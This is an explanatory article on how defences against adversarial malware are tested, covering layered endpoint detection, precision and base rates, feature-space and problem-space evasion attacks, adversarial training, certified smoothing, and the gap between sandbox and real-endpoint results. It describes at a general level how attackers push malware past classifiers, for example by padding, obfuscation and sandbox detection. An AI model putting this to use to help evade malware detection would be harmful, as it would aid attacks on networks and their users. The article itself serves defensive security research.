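# Testing defences against adversarial malware on real networks

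## Malware classifiers, the attacks on them and the offline test

Malware is software written to do harm, for example by stealing data or by encrypting a company's files for ransom. Antivirus products first recognised it by signatures, the byte patterns that analysts extract from samples they have already caught. A signature rarely matches a file that no analyst has seen, and the testing institute AV-TEST recorded more than 30 million new strains of malware and unwanted programs in the first half of 2026 (Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues, *FDM*, 2026). Security companies therefore also use malware classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to score a program, a file or a flow of network traffic as malicious or benign.

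An adversarial sample is malware that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it benign but it still does harm. Researchers have proposed many defences against such samples, and most of the evidence for them comes from offline tests, which use a stored, labelled dataset and involve no live machines or users. How well this evidence applies to a working network depends on where the classifier sits in the network and what surrounds it.

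### The path of an email attachment

When someone emails a Windows program to an employee as an attachment, the mail provider may scan it first. Gmail does, using a malware classifier whose security depends in part on a single neural network, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). If the message gets through, the file reaches an endpoint, which is a computer in use on a network, such as a laptop or server. Security software there runs a series of checks. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs their usual order from vendors' public documents. The most precise checks come first, and each later check handles only the files that the earlier ones left undecided.

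The first layer compares the file with lists. A blocklist holds signatures of known malware, and a file that matches one is classified as malware without further checks. An allowlist holds the digital fingerprints of known harmless programs. Vendors keep how their products work secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open pipeline of this kind, called OBELISK, and measured it layer by layer. List checks take hundredths of a second, and in OBELISK they correctly classified about 13% of the test files.

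A file that matches nothing passes to the static classifier, which examines it without running it. Software converts the file into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features, such as its size, the frequency of each byte value and the system functions it imports. The newest version of the widely used EMBER format, which Joyce, Zak and colleagues introduced in *EMBER2024* (2025), yields 2,568 numbers per Windows program. The classifier computes a score from these numbers in a fraction of a second.

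The faster versions of OBELISK apply two thresholds to the static classifier's score. A file that scores below the lower threshold counts as benign and may run, a file above the upper one counts as malware, and everything in between goes on to the third layer. With two thresholds, the static classifier settled about 80% of the test files by itself. A version with a single threshold passed on every file that the static classifier had not labelled as malware, and took at least four seconds per file on average. The faster design is less secure, because an attacker who pushes a file's score below the lower threshold evades the whole pipeline.

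If the attachment falls in between and the employee opens it, the program runs and the security software records a trace of what it does: which files it creates, which other programs it starts and which system settings it changes. A behavioural classifier then scores the trace. Kaya and colleagues call this the last line of defence. It is at a disadvantage because the malware is already active on a real machine by then. If the classifier detects malware, the security software quarantines or deletes the file and raises an alert.

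Some products also consult other machines. Microsoft says its Defender software sends an unknown file, or metadata about it, to a cloud service for closer examination. A vendor can also run the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine in which analysts or software watch what a program does. OBELISK's third layer similarly emulates a Windows machine, which takes roughly eight seconds per file. Kaya and colleagues consider such delays unacceptable for a decision on the endpoint, so the classifier there has only the trace from the user's own computer. However, most published behavioural classifiers were trained on sandbox traces, and their detection rates fall steeply on endpoints.

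Network-level detectors operate alongside this chain and score flows of traffic between machines. They may therefore catch the attachment's later effects, such as a connection to the attacker's server, even when every check on the endpoint has failed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one of their weaknesses with a dataset in which most attacks come from one region of the network. A detector trained on it may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of attacks.

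### Detection rate, false alarm rate and precision

A classifier's detection rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging an item lowers both rates, so a detection rate means little on its own. Researchers usually report it at a fixed false alarm rate, often 1%.

Neither number tells an analyst how likely it is that a particular alarm is real. That likelihood is the precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, and it depends also on the base rate, the share of all items reaching the classifier that are malicious. If D is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate and B the base rate, then

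precision = (B × D) / (B × D + (1 − B) × F)

The numerator is the share of all items that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign and flagged.

If 100 of 100,000 attachments are malicious (a base rate of 0.1%), a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 95 of the malicious files and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%. On a test collection in which half the files are malicious, the same classifier at the same threshold has a precision of 99%.

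Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought the idea of the base-rate fallacy to computer security. In his medical example, one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test for it is 99% accurate, yet a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He concluded that, because attacks are rare among network events, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness to the people who answer its alarms more than the detection rate does.

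### Feature space and problem space

Attacks on classifiers began with images, where an attacker can change any pixel slightly and still have a picture. But changing a single byte of a program's code can stop it from working, as Park and Yener point out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (2020). An attacker who treats a program like an image may therefore produce a file that evades the classifier but no longer works.

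Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalise this distinction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They separate the problem space, which contains the files, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that the classifier receives. A function called the feature mapping turns each file into its list. In a feature-space attack, the researcher searches for a change to a malicious file's numbers that flips the classifier's verdict. In a problem-space attack, the researcher alters the file itself, and the feature mapping determines the resulting numbers.

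For software there is usually no way to run the mapping backwards from a desired list of numbers to a file. Many files may share one list, and some lists belong to no working program. Features also move together, since inserting code to change one of them tends to change others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They set four conditions for a problem-space attack:

- the attacker has the means to make the alteration automatically;
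- the altered file still does what the original did, which the researcher checks with a set of tests, because no general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent;
- the file looks plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the alteration survives ordinary processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), researchers trained malware classifiers to resist feature-space attacks and then attacked them with working files. The training had no noticeable effect, even with four times the budget. The working files had moved through the feature space in different directions from the artificial examples, into regions that the training had not covered. Testing a defence only against altered feature values is therefore weak evidence that it will stop altered malware.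 Problem-space attacks can also be quick. On a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues produced working evasive apps in a few minutes each, against both a leading classifier and a version that other researchers had hardened.

### The main kinds of defence

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on adversarial samples so that it learns to catch them. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that it cut the average success rate of attacks on network-level detectors from 56% to 25%, though the gains varied by attack type. The result depends heavily on the samples and their labels. In *REPLICANT* (2026), classifiers trained on a more diverse set of altered files held up better against an unfamiliar attacker but lost some initial performance. In *Building an Adversarial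 Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), correctly labelled adversarial samples made a classifier harder to evade, while mislabelled ones badly damaged it.

Certified smoothing can guarantee that no small edit to a file would reverse the verdict on it, without relying on experience with past attacks. The defender makes many randomly damaged copies of the file, has the classifier judge each one, and takes the result of the vote. The guarantee holds if the margin of the vote is large enough. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) damaged the copies by deleting bytes at random. For 91% of their test files, the verdict was correct and guaranteed, with high probability, against any combination of up to 128 byte deletions, insertions and substitutions. But many attackers can change more than that, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors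 via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), and even the smallest padding attack that Ponte and colleagues used added about 500 bytes.

The more recent *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) makes 50 copies of a file's features, blanks out a random fifth of the feature groups in each, adds noise to some of the rest and takes the majority vote. The certificate covers changes to features. One edit to a file can change many features at once, so the certificate does not translate directly into a number of bytes that an attacker may change.

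An ensemble combines several classifiers, ideally of different design. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024), files that researchers had altered to beat one detector generally failed against others that examined files differently. An attacker can still target a majority of the detectors, but that takes heavier changes, which make the files easier to spot. Some systems add a second model solely to recognise adversarial samples. These models often do poorly once the attacker takes them into account, according to *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025).

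Retraining is the oldest of these measures. It addresses a broader problem called concept drift, in which malware and benign software change over time and a trained classifier becomes out of date. In the cycle Vhito and colleagues describe, endpoints upload suspicious files, the vendor's systems and analysts examine them, and the vendor sends updated signatures and an updated model to every endpoint. Retraining stays at least one cycle behind the attacker.

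### The offline test, step by step

Joyce and colleagues' EMBER2024 dataset shows how to run a careful offline test. They collected about 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with some 70 antivirus products. They took the same number of files each week, half malicious and half benign, and left out near-duplicates from the same week.

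To label the files, Joyce and colleagues obtained fresh antivirus scans at least 30 days after each file first appeared. They called a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and they discarded the rest. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because the doubtful files are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong. For this reason, Arp and colleagues advise against removing files with uncertain labels from test data.

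They then split the collection by date, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. A random split would let the classifier learn from files newer than those it is tested on, an error that Arp and colleagues found repeatedly in malware research. On the 606,000 test files, the trained classifier detected 94.48% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Joyce and colleagues added a harder test with 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, dropped from 0.997 to 0.572. Some of that drop occurred because the harder test also had 303,000 benign files, whereas the main test had equal numbers of malicious and benign files. The rest occurred because the malware was hard to recognise.

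To test a defence against adversarial malware, the researcher must also alter some of the malicious test files and score them again. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 files, using several attacks on each, and counted a file as evading the system if any of its versions got through. This rule is sensible because a real attacker needs only one version to work.

### What the offline test leaves out

On real endpoints, users open attachments and run the same program on differently configured machines, and its behaviour varies. Kaya and colleagues had more than 400 traces for some malware samples, each from a separate infection. An offline test has no such users, and one that uses a single sandbox trace per file misses this variation. Malware that recognises a sandbox may also do nothing there worth recording.

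An offline test also leaves out the other layers of defence, and this can bias the result in either direction. Lists may stop an adversarial sample before it reaches the classifier. In OBELISK's single-threshold version, they stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did. Testing the static classifier alone would miss this protection and make the system look weaker than it is. Testing a behavioural classifier on a stored collection would make it look stronger than it is, because the collection includes easy files that earlier layers would have removed.

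An offline test accounts for time only through the split between training and test data. EMBER2024 measures how a fixed classifier does over the 12 weeks after its training period, while a deployed product receives new signatures and models throughout. An offline test also lacks the infrastructure behind the malware. Many malicious programs need instructions from a remote server and stop working or behave differently when it shuts down. Kaya and colleagues therefore did not rerun samples from 2018 and used only traces that others had recorded within six months of each file's first appearance.

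Lastly, the offline test uses a fixed set of adversarial samples, so it omits an adaptive attacker, who learns about the defence and changes tactics. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker in most cases. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half had, at least in part, an inadequate account of the attacker. Even Ponte and colleagues, who modelled four levels of attacker knowledge, did not optimise attacks against the complete pipeline, because each attempt would have meant waiting for the emulator. They therefore describe their robustness figures as an upper bound. Such figures have fallen quickly elsewhere in machine learning. Huang and colleagues recall that a leading conference in 2018 accepted nine defence papers, and that other researchers had broken six of the defences months before it took place.

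## How much detection is lost outside the laboratory

Laboratory results for malware classifiers often fail to carry over to practice, as Cavallaro, Kinder and colleagues note in *Are Machine Learning Models for Malware Detection Ready for Prime Time?* (2023). Several teams have tried to measure how much detection is lost. Their results range from about one percentage point to nearly all of it, partly because some tests were closer to field conditions than others. Only one team scored traces from ordinary users' computers. Microsoft ran an experimental system on files awaiting expert review. The other researchers tested stored files from a different or less tidy source than the training data, which is closer to field conditions but still an offline test.

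### Behavioural classifiers on users' computers

Kaya and colleagues used about a million traces that an antivirus vendor had recorded on its customers' Windows computers, in more than 100 countries, between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 26,000 programs that customers had run during normal use, after the vendor's earlier checks had failed to settle whether the programs were harmful. The researchers counted a program as malware if more than five antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, and about 900 programs met that test.

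Kaya and colleagues also gathered sandbox traces for about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from the same period. The traces came from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American. Because each source logs different things, they kept only the types of action that all the sources record, such as creating files, processes and registry keys (entries in the Windows settings database). They trained on programs that first appeared before April 1, 2018 and tested on later ones.

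They tried three published designs. The simplest counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, and the other two are neural networks that process a trace as if it were text. For each program in the endpoint test, they picked one trace at random from the first day anyone ran it. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table gives the detection rates for the best design at a false alarm rate of 1%.

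| Training traces | Test traces | Method | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | Standard | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | Standard | about 17% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | Standard | about 49% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | With fixes | about 22% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | With fixes | about 52% |

The simplest design did best on endpoints. Trained on endpoint traces, it detected 49.5% of the malware, while the neural networks detected 43.5% and 42.8%. Even a change of sandbox reduced detection. A classifier that detected 95% of malware in traces from the Chinese sandbox detected about 61% in traces from the American one.

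These figures apply only to malware that the earlier layers of defence missed, so a rate of 17% does not mean that 83% of all malware gets through. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a pipeline whose earlier layers catch 95% of malware. If the behavioural classifier caught 95% of the remainder, as in the laboratory, one malicious program in 400 would escape. If it caught 49%, about one in 39 would escape, and if it caught 17%, about one in 24. The overall detection rate would still look high in all three cases, but 10 to 17 times as much malware would escape at the two lower rates as at the laboratory rate.

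### Why the detection rate fell

Much of the loss occurs because the classifier sits at the end of the pipeline, where few easy files remain. Generic malware, which fits no known family, made up 23.8% of the malware on endpoints, compared with 4.8% in the sandbox collection. The sandbox-trained classifier detected only 38% of generic malware, even in sandbox traces. When Kaya and colleagues resampled their sandbox test set to match the mix of malware families on endpoints, the detection rate dropped from 93% to 63%, although every trace still came from the same sandbox.

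The benign programs were also harder to classify. Microsoft was the most common publisher of benign programs in the endpoint test set, and nearly all of its files were Defender updates. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and the classifier gave them scores about 2.5 times the average for benign programs. The sandbox test set contained only two Defender updates.

Programs also behave differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues measured this with a compression distance, which is close to 0 when two traces are nearly identical and close to 1 when they have little in common. For the WannaCry ransomware, the average distance between two traces from the same sandbox was 0.16 or less. It was 0.44 between two endpoints and 0.67 between the Chinese sandbox and an endpoint. Benign software can vary even more. Traces of programs from the browser maker Opera were 0.05 apart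 in the Chinese sandbox and 0.69 apart on endpoints.

The launcher for the game platform Roblox shows how this happens. On some users' computers it downloaded a long list of game files, and on others it started the game. One sandbox recorded only the download. The other recorded only the creation of a log file, probably because the program could not reach the internet. A classifier trained on the sandbox traces would have had no example of the launcher starting a game.

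This variation also affects the verdicts. Even when Kaya and colleagues trained a classifier on endpoint traces, its scores for a single malicious program had an average standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points across that program's traces, compared with 5.6 for a benign program. The classifier can therefore catch a program on one computer and miss it on another.

Classifiers trained on sandbox traces also learn cues that do not hold elsewhere. Earlier researchers estimated that 40% to 80% of malware uses at least one technique to evade sandboxes. Such malware often stops early when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a short trace, so the classifier learned to treat short traces as a sign of malware. This helped in the laboratory, where the detection rate was 90% for families that probably evade sandboxes and 83% for the rest. On endpoints, the malware had no sandbox to detect, and short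 traces were no more likely to be malicious than long ones. The detection rate there was 20% for those families and 23% for the rest.

Other false cues came from the software installed on each sandbox. The Chinese sandbox had a Chinese web browser, Sogou Explorer, which some malware attaches itself to. The browser appeared in 9% of the traces in that sandbox's training data, all of them from malware. On endpoints it appeared in 0.2% of programs' traces, none of them malicious. Spotify and the programming language Python were similar false cues in the American sandbox. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such artefacts.

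The last cause is how researchers choose their test files. Many discard borderline files, on which antivirus products disagree. Kaya and colleagues counted a file as borderline if between one and 19 products flagged it. By that definition, 28% of the endpoint test set was borderline, compared with 16% of the sandbox test set. When they removed these files, the detection rate of the endpoint-trained classifier rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. Researchers who discard borderline files would thus overstate this classifier's detection rate on endpoints by about 17 points.

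Borderline files also damage training. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in the endpoint training data were labelled malware because more than five products had flagged them. None of the 29 Roblox programs in the test data were labelled malware. As a result, the classifier gave harmless Roblox programs suspiciously high scores.

### The fixes and the limits of the endpoint data

Kaya and colleagues tried a remedy for most of these causes. They resampled the sandbox training data to match the mix of malware families seen on endpoints, which raised detection from 16.7% to 20.0%. Giving every family equal weight, a standard technique in machine learning, lowered it to 15.9%. They used soft labels to account for doubtful labels, marking a file flagged by a few products as partly suspicious. This added about one point for the simplest design and almost six for one of the neural networks. They also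 trained classifiers to form similar internal representations of two traces of the same program from different machines, so that they would rely less on features of any one machine. Together these steps produced the 22% and 52% in the table.

They also tested a common safeguard against concept drift, in which the classifier declines to judge traces that look unlike its training data. When set to reject 5% of sandbox traces, it rejected 31% of the malicious and about 20% of the benign traces from endpoints, and still detected only 20% of the malware it accepted. In earlier work on drift, such tools had mostly rejected malware. Here a large share of the benign software looked unfamiliar too, from the first day of use.

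Some weaknesses of the study make its figures too favourable to the classifiers. Kaya and colleagues had so little endpoint malware that they set none aside for choosing between versions of a model. Instead, they trained many versions and reported the average of the 20 that did best on the test data. When they chose versions by performance on the training sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data might do, the 16.7% fell to 11.2%. They also scored complete traces, whereas a product should stop ransomware before it finishes encrypting files.

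A vendor with far more training data, however, could probably do better than 49%. Detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as Kaya and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their endpoint data, but they doubt that more data would close the gap to 95%.

The endpoint test set held only about 400 malicious programs. By the usual formula for a proportion, chance could move a result of 49% by about five points either way. The drop from 95% is much too large for chance to explain, but the gains from the fixes are only about five points, so they are less certain. All the endpoint traces come from one vendor's customers in 2018, and Kaya and colleagues knew of no other such collection that researchers had analysed. They argue that the gap between sandbox and endpoint does not depend on the threats of a particular year. That is plausible for the causes of the gap, but its size today is unknown.

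### Android classifiers, 2014 and 2026

Researchers had seen a large gap on Android phones a decade earlier. For *Empirical Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors for Android* (2014), Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues downloaded nearly 52,000 free apps from Google Play and added more than 1,200 known malicious apps from the Genome research collection. They built 960 classifiers, varying the learning algorithm, the number of features and the ratio of benign to malicious apps in training.

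Their laboratory test used the Genome malware and a small sample of the Google Play apps. They split these into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The median F-measure, also called F1, was 0.91. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it equals 1 for a perfect classifier and falls towards 0 if either component does.

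In their "in the wild" test, they trained on the same small set and applied each classifier to the remaining 48,000 to 51,000 Google Play apps. Median precision dropped from 0.94 to 0.11, and most classifiers detected almost no malware, so most F-measures were close to 0. Only one classifier reached a detection rate of 0.45, and it did so by flagging half of the apps.

To look for the cause of the gap, Allix and colleagues used VirusTotal labels for both training and testing, removed suspected malware from the benign training apps, and compared four learning algorithms. Cleaning the training data helped slightly, but the gap remained each time. The rarity of malware does not explain it either. By VirusTotal's labels, 16% of the Google Play apps were malicious, so flagging apps at random would have given a precision of about 0.16, which is better than the classifiers' median of 0.11. A more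 likely cause is that the classifiers had learned to recognise only the malware in Genome, which differed from the malware in Google Play. Allix and colleagues left the reasons to future work and noted that a gap in their own classifiers does not prove that others have one.

Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested other researchers' detectors in *The Illusion of Success*. Of the 158 papers they found proposing a learned Android malware detector, only 27 had public code. They set aside two detectors that needed to run the apps, and 15 of the remaining 25 would not work without major repairs. They chose six prominent detectors from the other ten.

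Tegegn and Rubin collected 115,558 apps from Google Play, dating from 2011 to 2023. They trained six malware detectors on two years of apps and tested them on the next two, repeating this for different periods. The detectors' average F1 score ranged from 65% to 94% depending on the period, whereas papers in this field typically report about 95%. The detectors tended to do well or badly in the same periods and to misclassify the same apps. Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the variation comes mostly from the difficulty of the data and little from the choice of detector.

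They also built a deliberately poor classifier that looks only at the names of the packages that group an app's code, which a malware author can choose freely. Its F1 score was on average only about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors, and in one period it beat all six. The established detectors may therefore owe part of their success to similarly superficial patterns.

In a second collection, the malware came from a repository called VirusShare and the benign apps from elsewhere, as in much published work. Almost all the detectors scored higher on this collection. Its malicious apps averaged 7.3 megabytes and its benign ones 17.5, so file size alone could partly separate them. The F1 score dropped by about 20% on average in both collections when Tegegn and Rubin made nine in ten test apps benign, which lowered precision.

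These losses are much smaller than those Allix and colleagues found. One probable reason is that Tegegn and Rubin took their training and test malware from the same store, whereas the Genome malware came from outside that store. They also excluded apps that between one and four antivirus products had flagged. The endpoint results on borderline files suggest that excluding these apps made their test easier than real use.

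### Static Windows classifiers on other collections

For static classifiers on Windows, the closest equivalent to a test outside the laboratory is a test on files that someone else collected. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained classifiers on two public collections, EMBER and BODMAS, and tested them on four others. All six describe files with the same 2,381 features, which the researchers reduced to as few as 128.

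They then added a third collection, ERMDS, and repeated the training. ERMDS consists largely of obfuscated files, whose code has been rewritten or packed to make it harder to analyse. The table shows how the type of classifier that did best on the training collections performed elsewhere, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Test files | Trained on EMBER and BODMAS | ERMDS added to training |
|---|---|---|
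| Held-out part of the training collections | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM, malware found in use in 2022 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| INFERNO, malware built with attack-simulation tools | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M, files from 2017 to 2019 | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS, obfuscated files from 2022 | 9.4% | (used in training) |

The classifier did almost as well on TRITIUM, which is newer than its training data, as on its own test set, but it did badly on SOREL-20M, which dates from roughly the same years as the training data. The age of the files therefore does not explain these results, and differences in how people gathered and processed the collections probably matter more. Vieira and colleagues mention poor feature compatibility between public datasets as a general problem, so part of the loss on SOREL-20M may come from data preparation and would not occur in a product that computes its own features.

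The effect of adding obfuscated files to the training data is directly relevant to adversarial training. Adding them lowered the score on the held-out files by 0.6 points, but detection on SOREL-20M dropped from 35.5% to 6.0%. Other types of classifier did better on SOREL-20M, but the best result still fell from 54.6% to 25.4%. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the obfuscated files and the rest. A researcher who checked only the held-out files would have concluded that the extra training data did almost no harm.

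### Project Ire on known drivers and on hard files

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype AI agent that takes programs apart to find out what they do, as a reverse engineer would. It first identifies the file's type and structure. Software tools then reconstruct the possible paths through the program's code, and a language model calls further tools to examine the important functions one by one. The system logs its findings as a chain of evidence, which a separate tool can check for unsupported claims. It then writes a report and labels the file malicious or benign.

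Microsoft tested Project Ire on two sets of files. The first contained publicly available Windows drivers, which are programs that let the operating system work with hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database of drivers that attackers use, and the benign ones from Windows Update. Project Ire detected 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones, with a precision of 0.98. The second set contained nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that were due for manual review. Project Ire detected 26% of the malicious files in this set and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones, with a precision of 0.89.

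The fall from 0.83 to 0.26 does not measure how much detection is lost outside the laboratory, because too many things changed at once. The first test contained only drivers, while Microsoft does not describe the hard files as drivers. The benign and malicious drivers came from separate sources, as in Tegegn and Rubin's VirusShare collection, so some superficial difference may have helped the language model tell them apart. The drivers were also public, so the model may have come across some of them, or discussions of them, in its training data, whereas all the hard files dated from after its training ended. Finally, the hard files were by definition those that other tools had failed on. A fair comparison would require ordinary and hard files of the same type, from the same period and source.

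The precision figures need care as well. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the number of malicious files per benign file in a test:

B / (1 − B) = P / (1 − P) × F / D

Here B is the base rate, P the precision, F the false alarm rate and D the detection rate. For the hard files, the ratio of malicious to harmless files is about 1.2, so roughly 55% were malicious. The driver test had a similar mix. The precision of 0.89 therefore applies to a queue of files already under strong suspicion, and it would be far lower on a stream of mostly harmless files.

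The result is still useful for that queue, because Project Ire correctly flagged about a quarter of the malware among files that would otherwise have gone to human experts. Microsoft planned to use the system inside its Defender organisation. Like the endpoint figures of Kaya and colleagues, the detection rate of 0.26 applies only to what earlier checks left over, so it doesn't estimate how much malware Defender catches.

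### Artefacts in network-traffic datasets

Network-level detectors have a problem similar to the sandbox problem, because researchers often produce the traffic for a dataset themselves. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, examined a published classifier that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. The classifier doesn't detect malware, but it works on the same sort of data. They altered bytes in the packet headers, which carry delivery information, and ran the classifier again on the altered traffic.

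According to Jacobs's slides on the work, the classifier's average F1 score on the untouched data was 0.955. Altering three particular bytes did not change the score, but altering the first 64 bytes reduced it to 0.734, and altering the first 128 reduced it to 0.398. The classifier had relied heavily on the headers and had learned little about the traffic that would survive such changes.

A drop like this does not by itself prove that the headers contained an artefact, since altering them also removes legitimate information. But a later paper, *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), attributes the original high score to how the dataset's creators put it together. It also explains why such artefacts are hard to avoid. Researchers who generate traffic in an artificial network know exactly which of it is malicious, but they rarely know a real network well enough to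 imitate it. Traffic from a real network is more representative, but it is increasingly encrypted and difficult to label.

More recent work has found similar flaws in data on attacks. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) examines two public collections of malicious and benign traffic, CICIDS-2017 and CIRA-CIC-DoHBrw2020. One of the shortcuts it identifies is that benign and malicious traffic are recorded in different formats, with different link-layer types. A classifier could learn to tell the formats apart and score well without learning anything about attacks.

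Duplicate samples also inflate test scores. Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues (2025), in *When Simple Model Just Works*, analysed 12 datasets for traffic classification. In most of them, more than half the samples were duplicates with identical sequences of packets. The usual ways of splitting the data put copies of the same sample in both the training and the test set, so a classifier can score well by memorising training samples.

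### What remains unmeasured for adversarial malware

Nearly all this evidence concerns ordinary malware. Kaya and colleagues did not study attacks on their classifiers, although they expected such attacks to succeed. INFERNO and ERMDS come closer because they include malware built or disguised to avoid detection. But nobody altered those files to beat the particular classifiers that Vieira and colleagues tested, and none of those classifiers had a defence designed for such an attack. None of these studies compared the same classifier with and without an adversarial defence on a working network, so how well such defences perform in the field is largely unmeasured.

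Detection losses on ordinary malware cannot simply be applied to adversarial malware, because conditions outside the laboratory could either hurt or help a defence. If a behavioural classifier detects 17% of the ordinary malware that reaches it, most attackers have no need to disguise their programs. A defence that makes this classifier harder to fool would then protect very little, however well it did in a sandbox. But an attacker who adjusts a program until the classifier labels its trace harmless on a test machine cannot be sure that it will leave the same trace on the victim's computer, so some attacks that work in the laboratory may fail outside it.

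Kaya and colleagues let other researchers submit a trained behavioural classifier, which the team scores on its endpoint traces. Someone with defended and undefended versions of the same classifier could submit both to find out whether the defence reduces detection or adds false alarms on real computers. This would not show whether the defence stops adversarial malware, because all the traces come from programs that people happened to run in 2018, and none of those programs were altered to evade the submitted classifier.

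## Stating the claim and the attacker before testing

No test can refute a bare claim that a defence is robust. If an attack gets through, the defence's developers can say it was unrealistic, and if none does, nobody can tell whether the testers tried hard enough. The claim is testable only if the testers write down in advance which result would prove it wrong. They therefore have to specify the system they are testing, the malware they start from, what the attacker knows and may do, and what counts as a pass.

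### The terms of a testable claim

The claim should name the system it covers. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues observe in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models form part of larger pipelines. A test of the static classifier alone can show whether adversarial training made it harder to fool, but only a test of the whole pipeline can show whether fewer malicious files reach users. The claim should also specify the product's version and settings, and whether the product can contact the vendor's cloud service. Results from VirusTotal, for example, may not apply to the products that customers install, because vendors may use different settings on VirusTotal.

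The attacker's knowledge is part of the threat model. In a white-box test the attacker has the complete model under test and its training data, and in a black-box test only the model's inputs and outputs. Everything in between is grey-box, a term that Park and Yener consider too broad to use without a careful definition. The studies they reviewed did not agree on whether the attacker has the malware's source code, and having it makes many alterations easier. Listing what the attacker has is therefore better than relying on one of these labels.

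The number of tries matters because one success is enough for the attacker. If each altered version of a file has a chance p of evading the classifier, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions evades it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of evading the defence, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500. These figures assume that tries are independent, which real ones are not, since attackers learn from failures and some files may resist every alteration. Even so, a detection rate for altered malware means little unless the number of tries is also reported.

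The claim should also limit the changes an attacker may make, because some changes that defeat a classifier have drawbacks few attackers would accept. One tool that researchers used in 2026 made malicious files more than ten times larger on average, and another produced some files over a gigabyte, which VirusTotal rejected.

Finally, the altered malware must still work. If an alteration breaks a program, a classifier that labels it benign has made no mistake. Testers can list the harmful actions that define the original program and check that the altered version still performs them. Comparing whole traces would be too strict, since even the original program's traces vary from machine to machine.

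### A template and an example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to switch to an adversarially trained version of the static classifier in its endpoint software. The table's left column is a template for the claim, and the right column fills it in with illustrative numbers.

| The claim states | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The endpoint product with all its layers on and its updates frozen on the first day of the test |
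| Starting files | 400 malicious Windows programs from the past three months, all of which the product blocks when they are unaltered, with either version of the classifier |
| Attacker's knowledge | How the product and the defence work, but not the classifier's parameters; after each try, the attacker learns only whether the product blocked the file |
| Tries | 200 altered versions of each file |
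| Permitted changes | Any automated alteration that leaves the file at most 1.5 times its original size |
| Working malware | In a sandbox, the altered file performs every action on a list drawn up for the original |
| Pass mark | For at least 320 of the 400 files, the product blocks every working version, and it flags at most 0.1% of a stated set of benign programs |
| Comparison | Under the same attack, the product with the old classifier lets through at least 40 more files |

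The claim is false if 81 files each have at least one working version that gets through, if the product raises too many false alarms, or if the old classifier does nearly as well. The test includes the old classifier because the other layers might block 320 files without adversarial training.

A pass would support only this claim. If someone later evaded the product with 5,000 tries per file, the claim would still be true, but the company would have to ask whether 200 tries had been a sensible limit.

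### Rubik and the choice of attacker

The choice of attacker can decide the result. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Rubik, a framework built to find out when adversarial training works. Rubik varies the data, the features, the type of classifier and the training settings, such as which attack generates the adversarial samples, how many features it may change and what share of the malware it alters.

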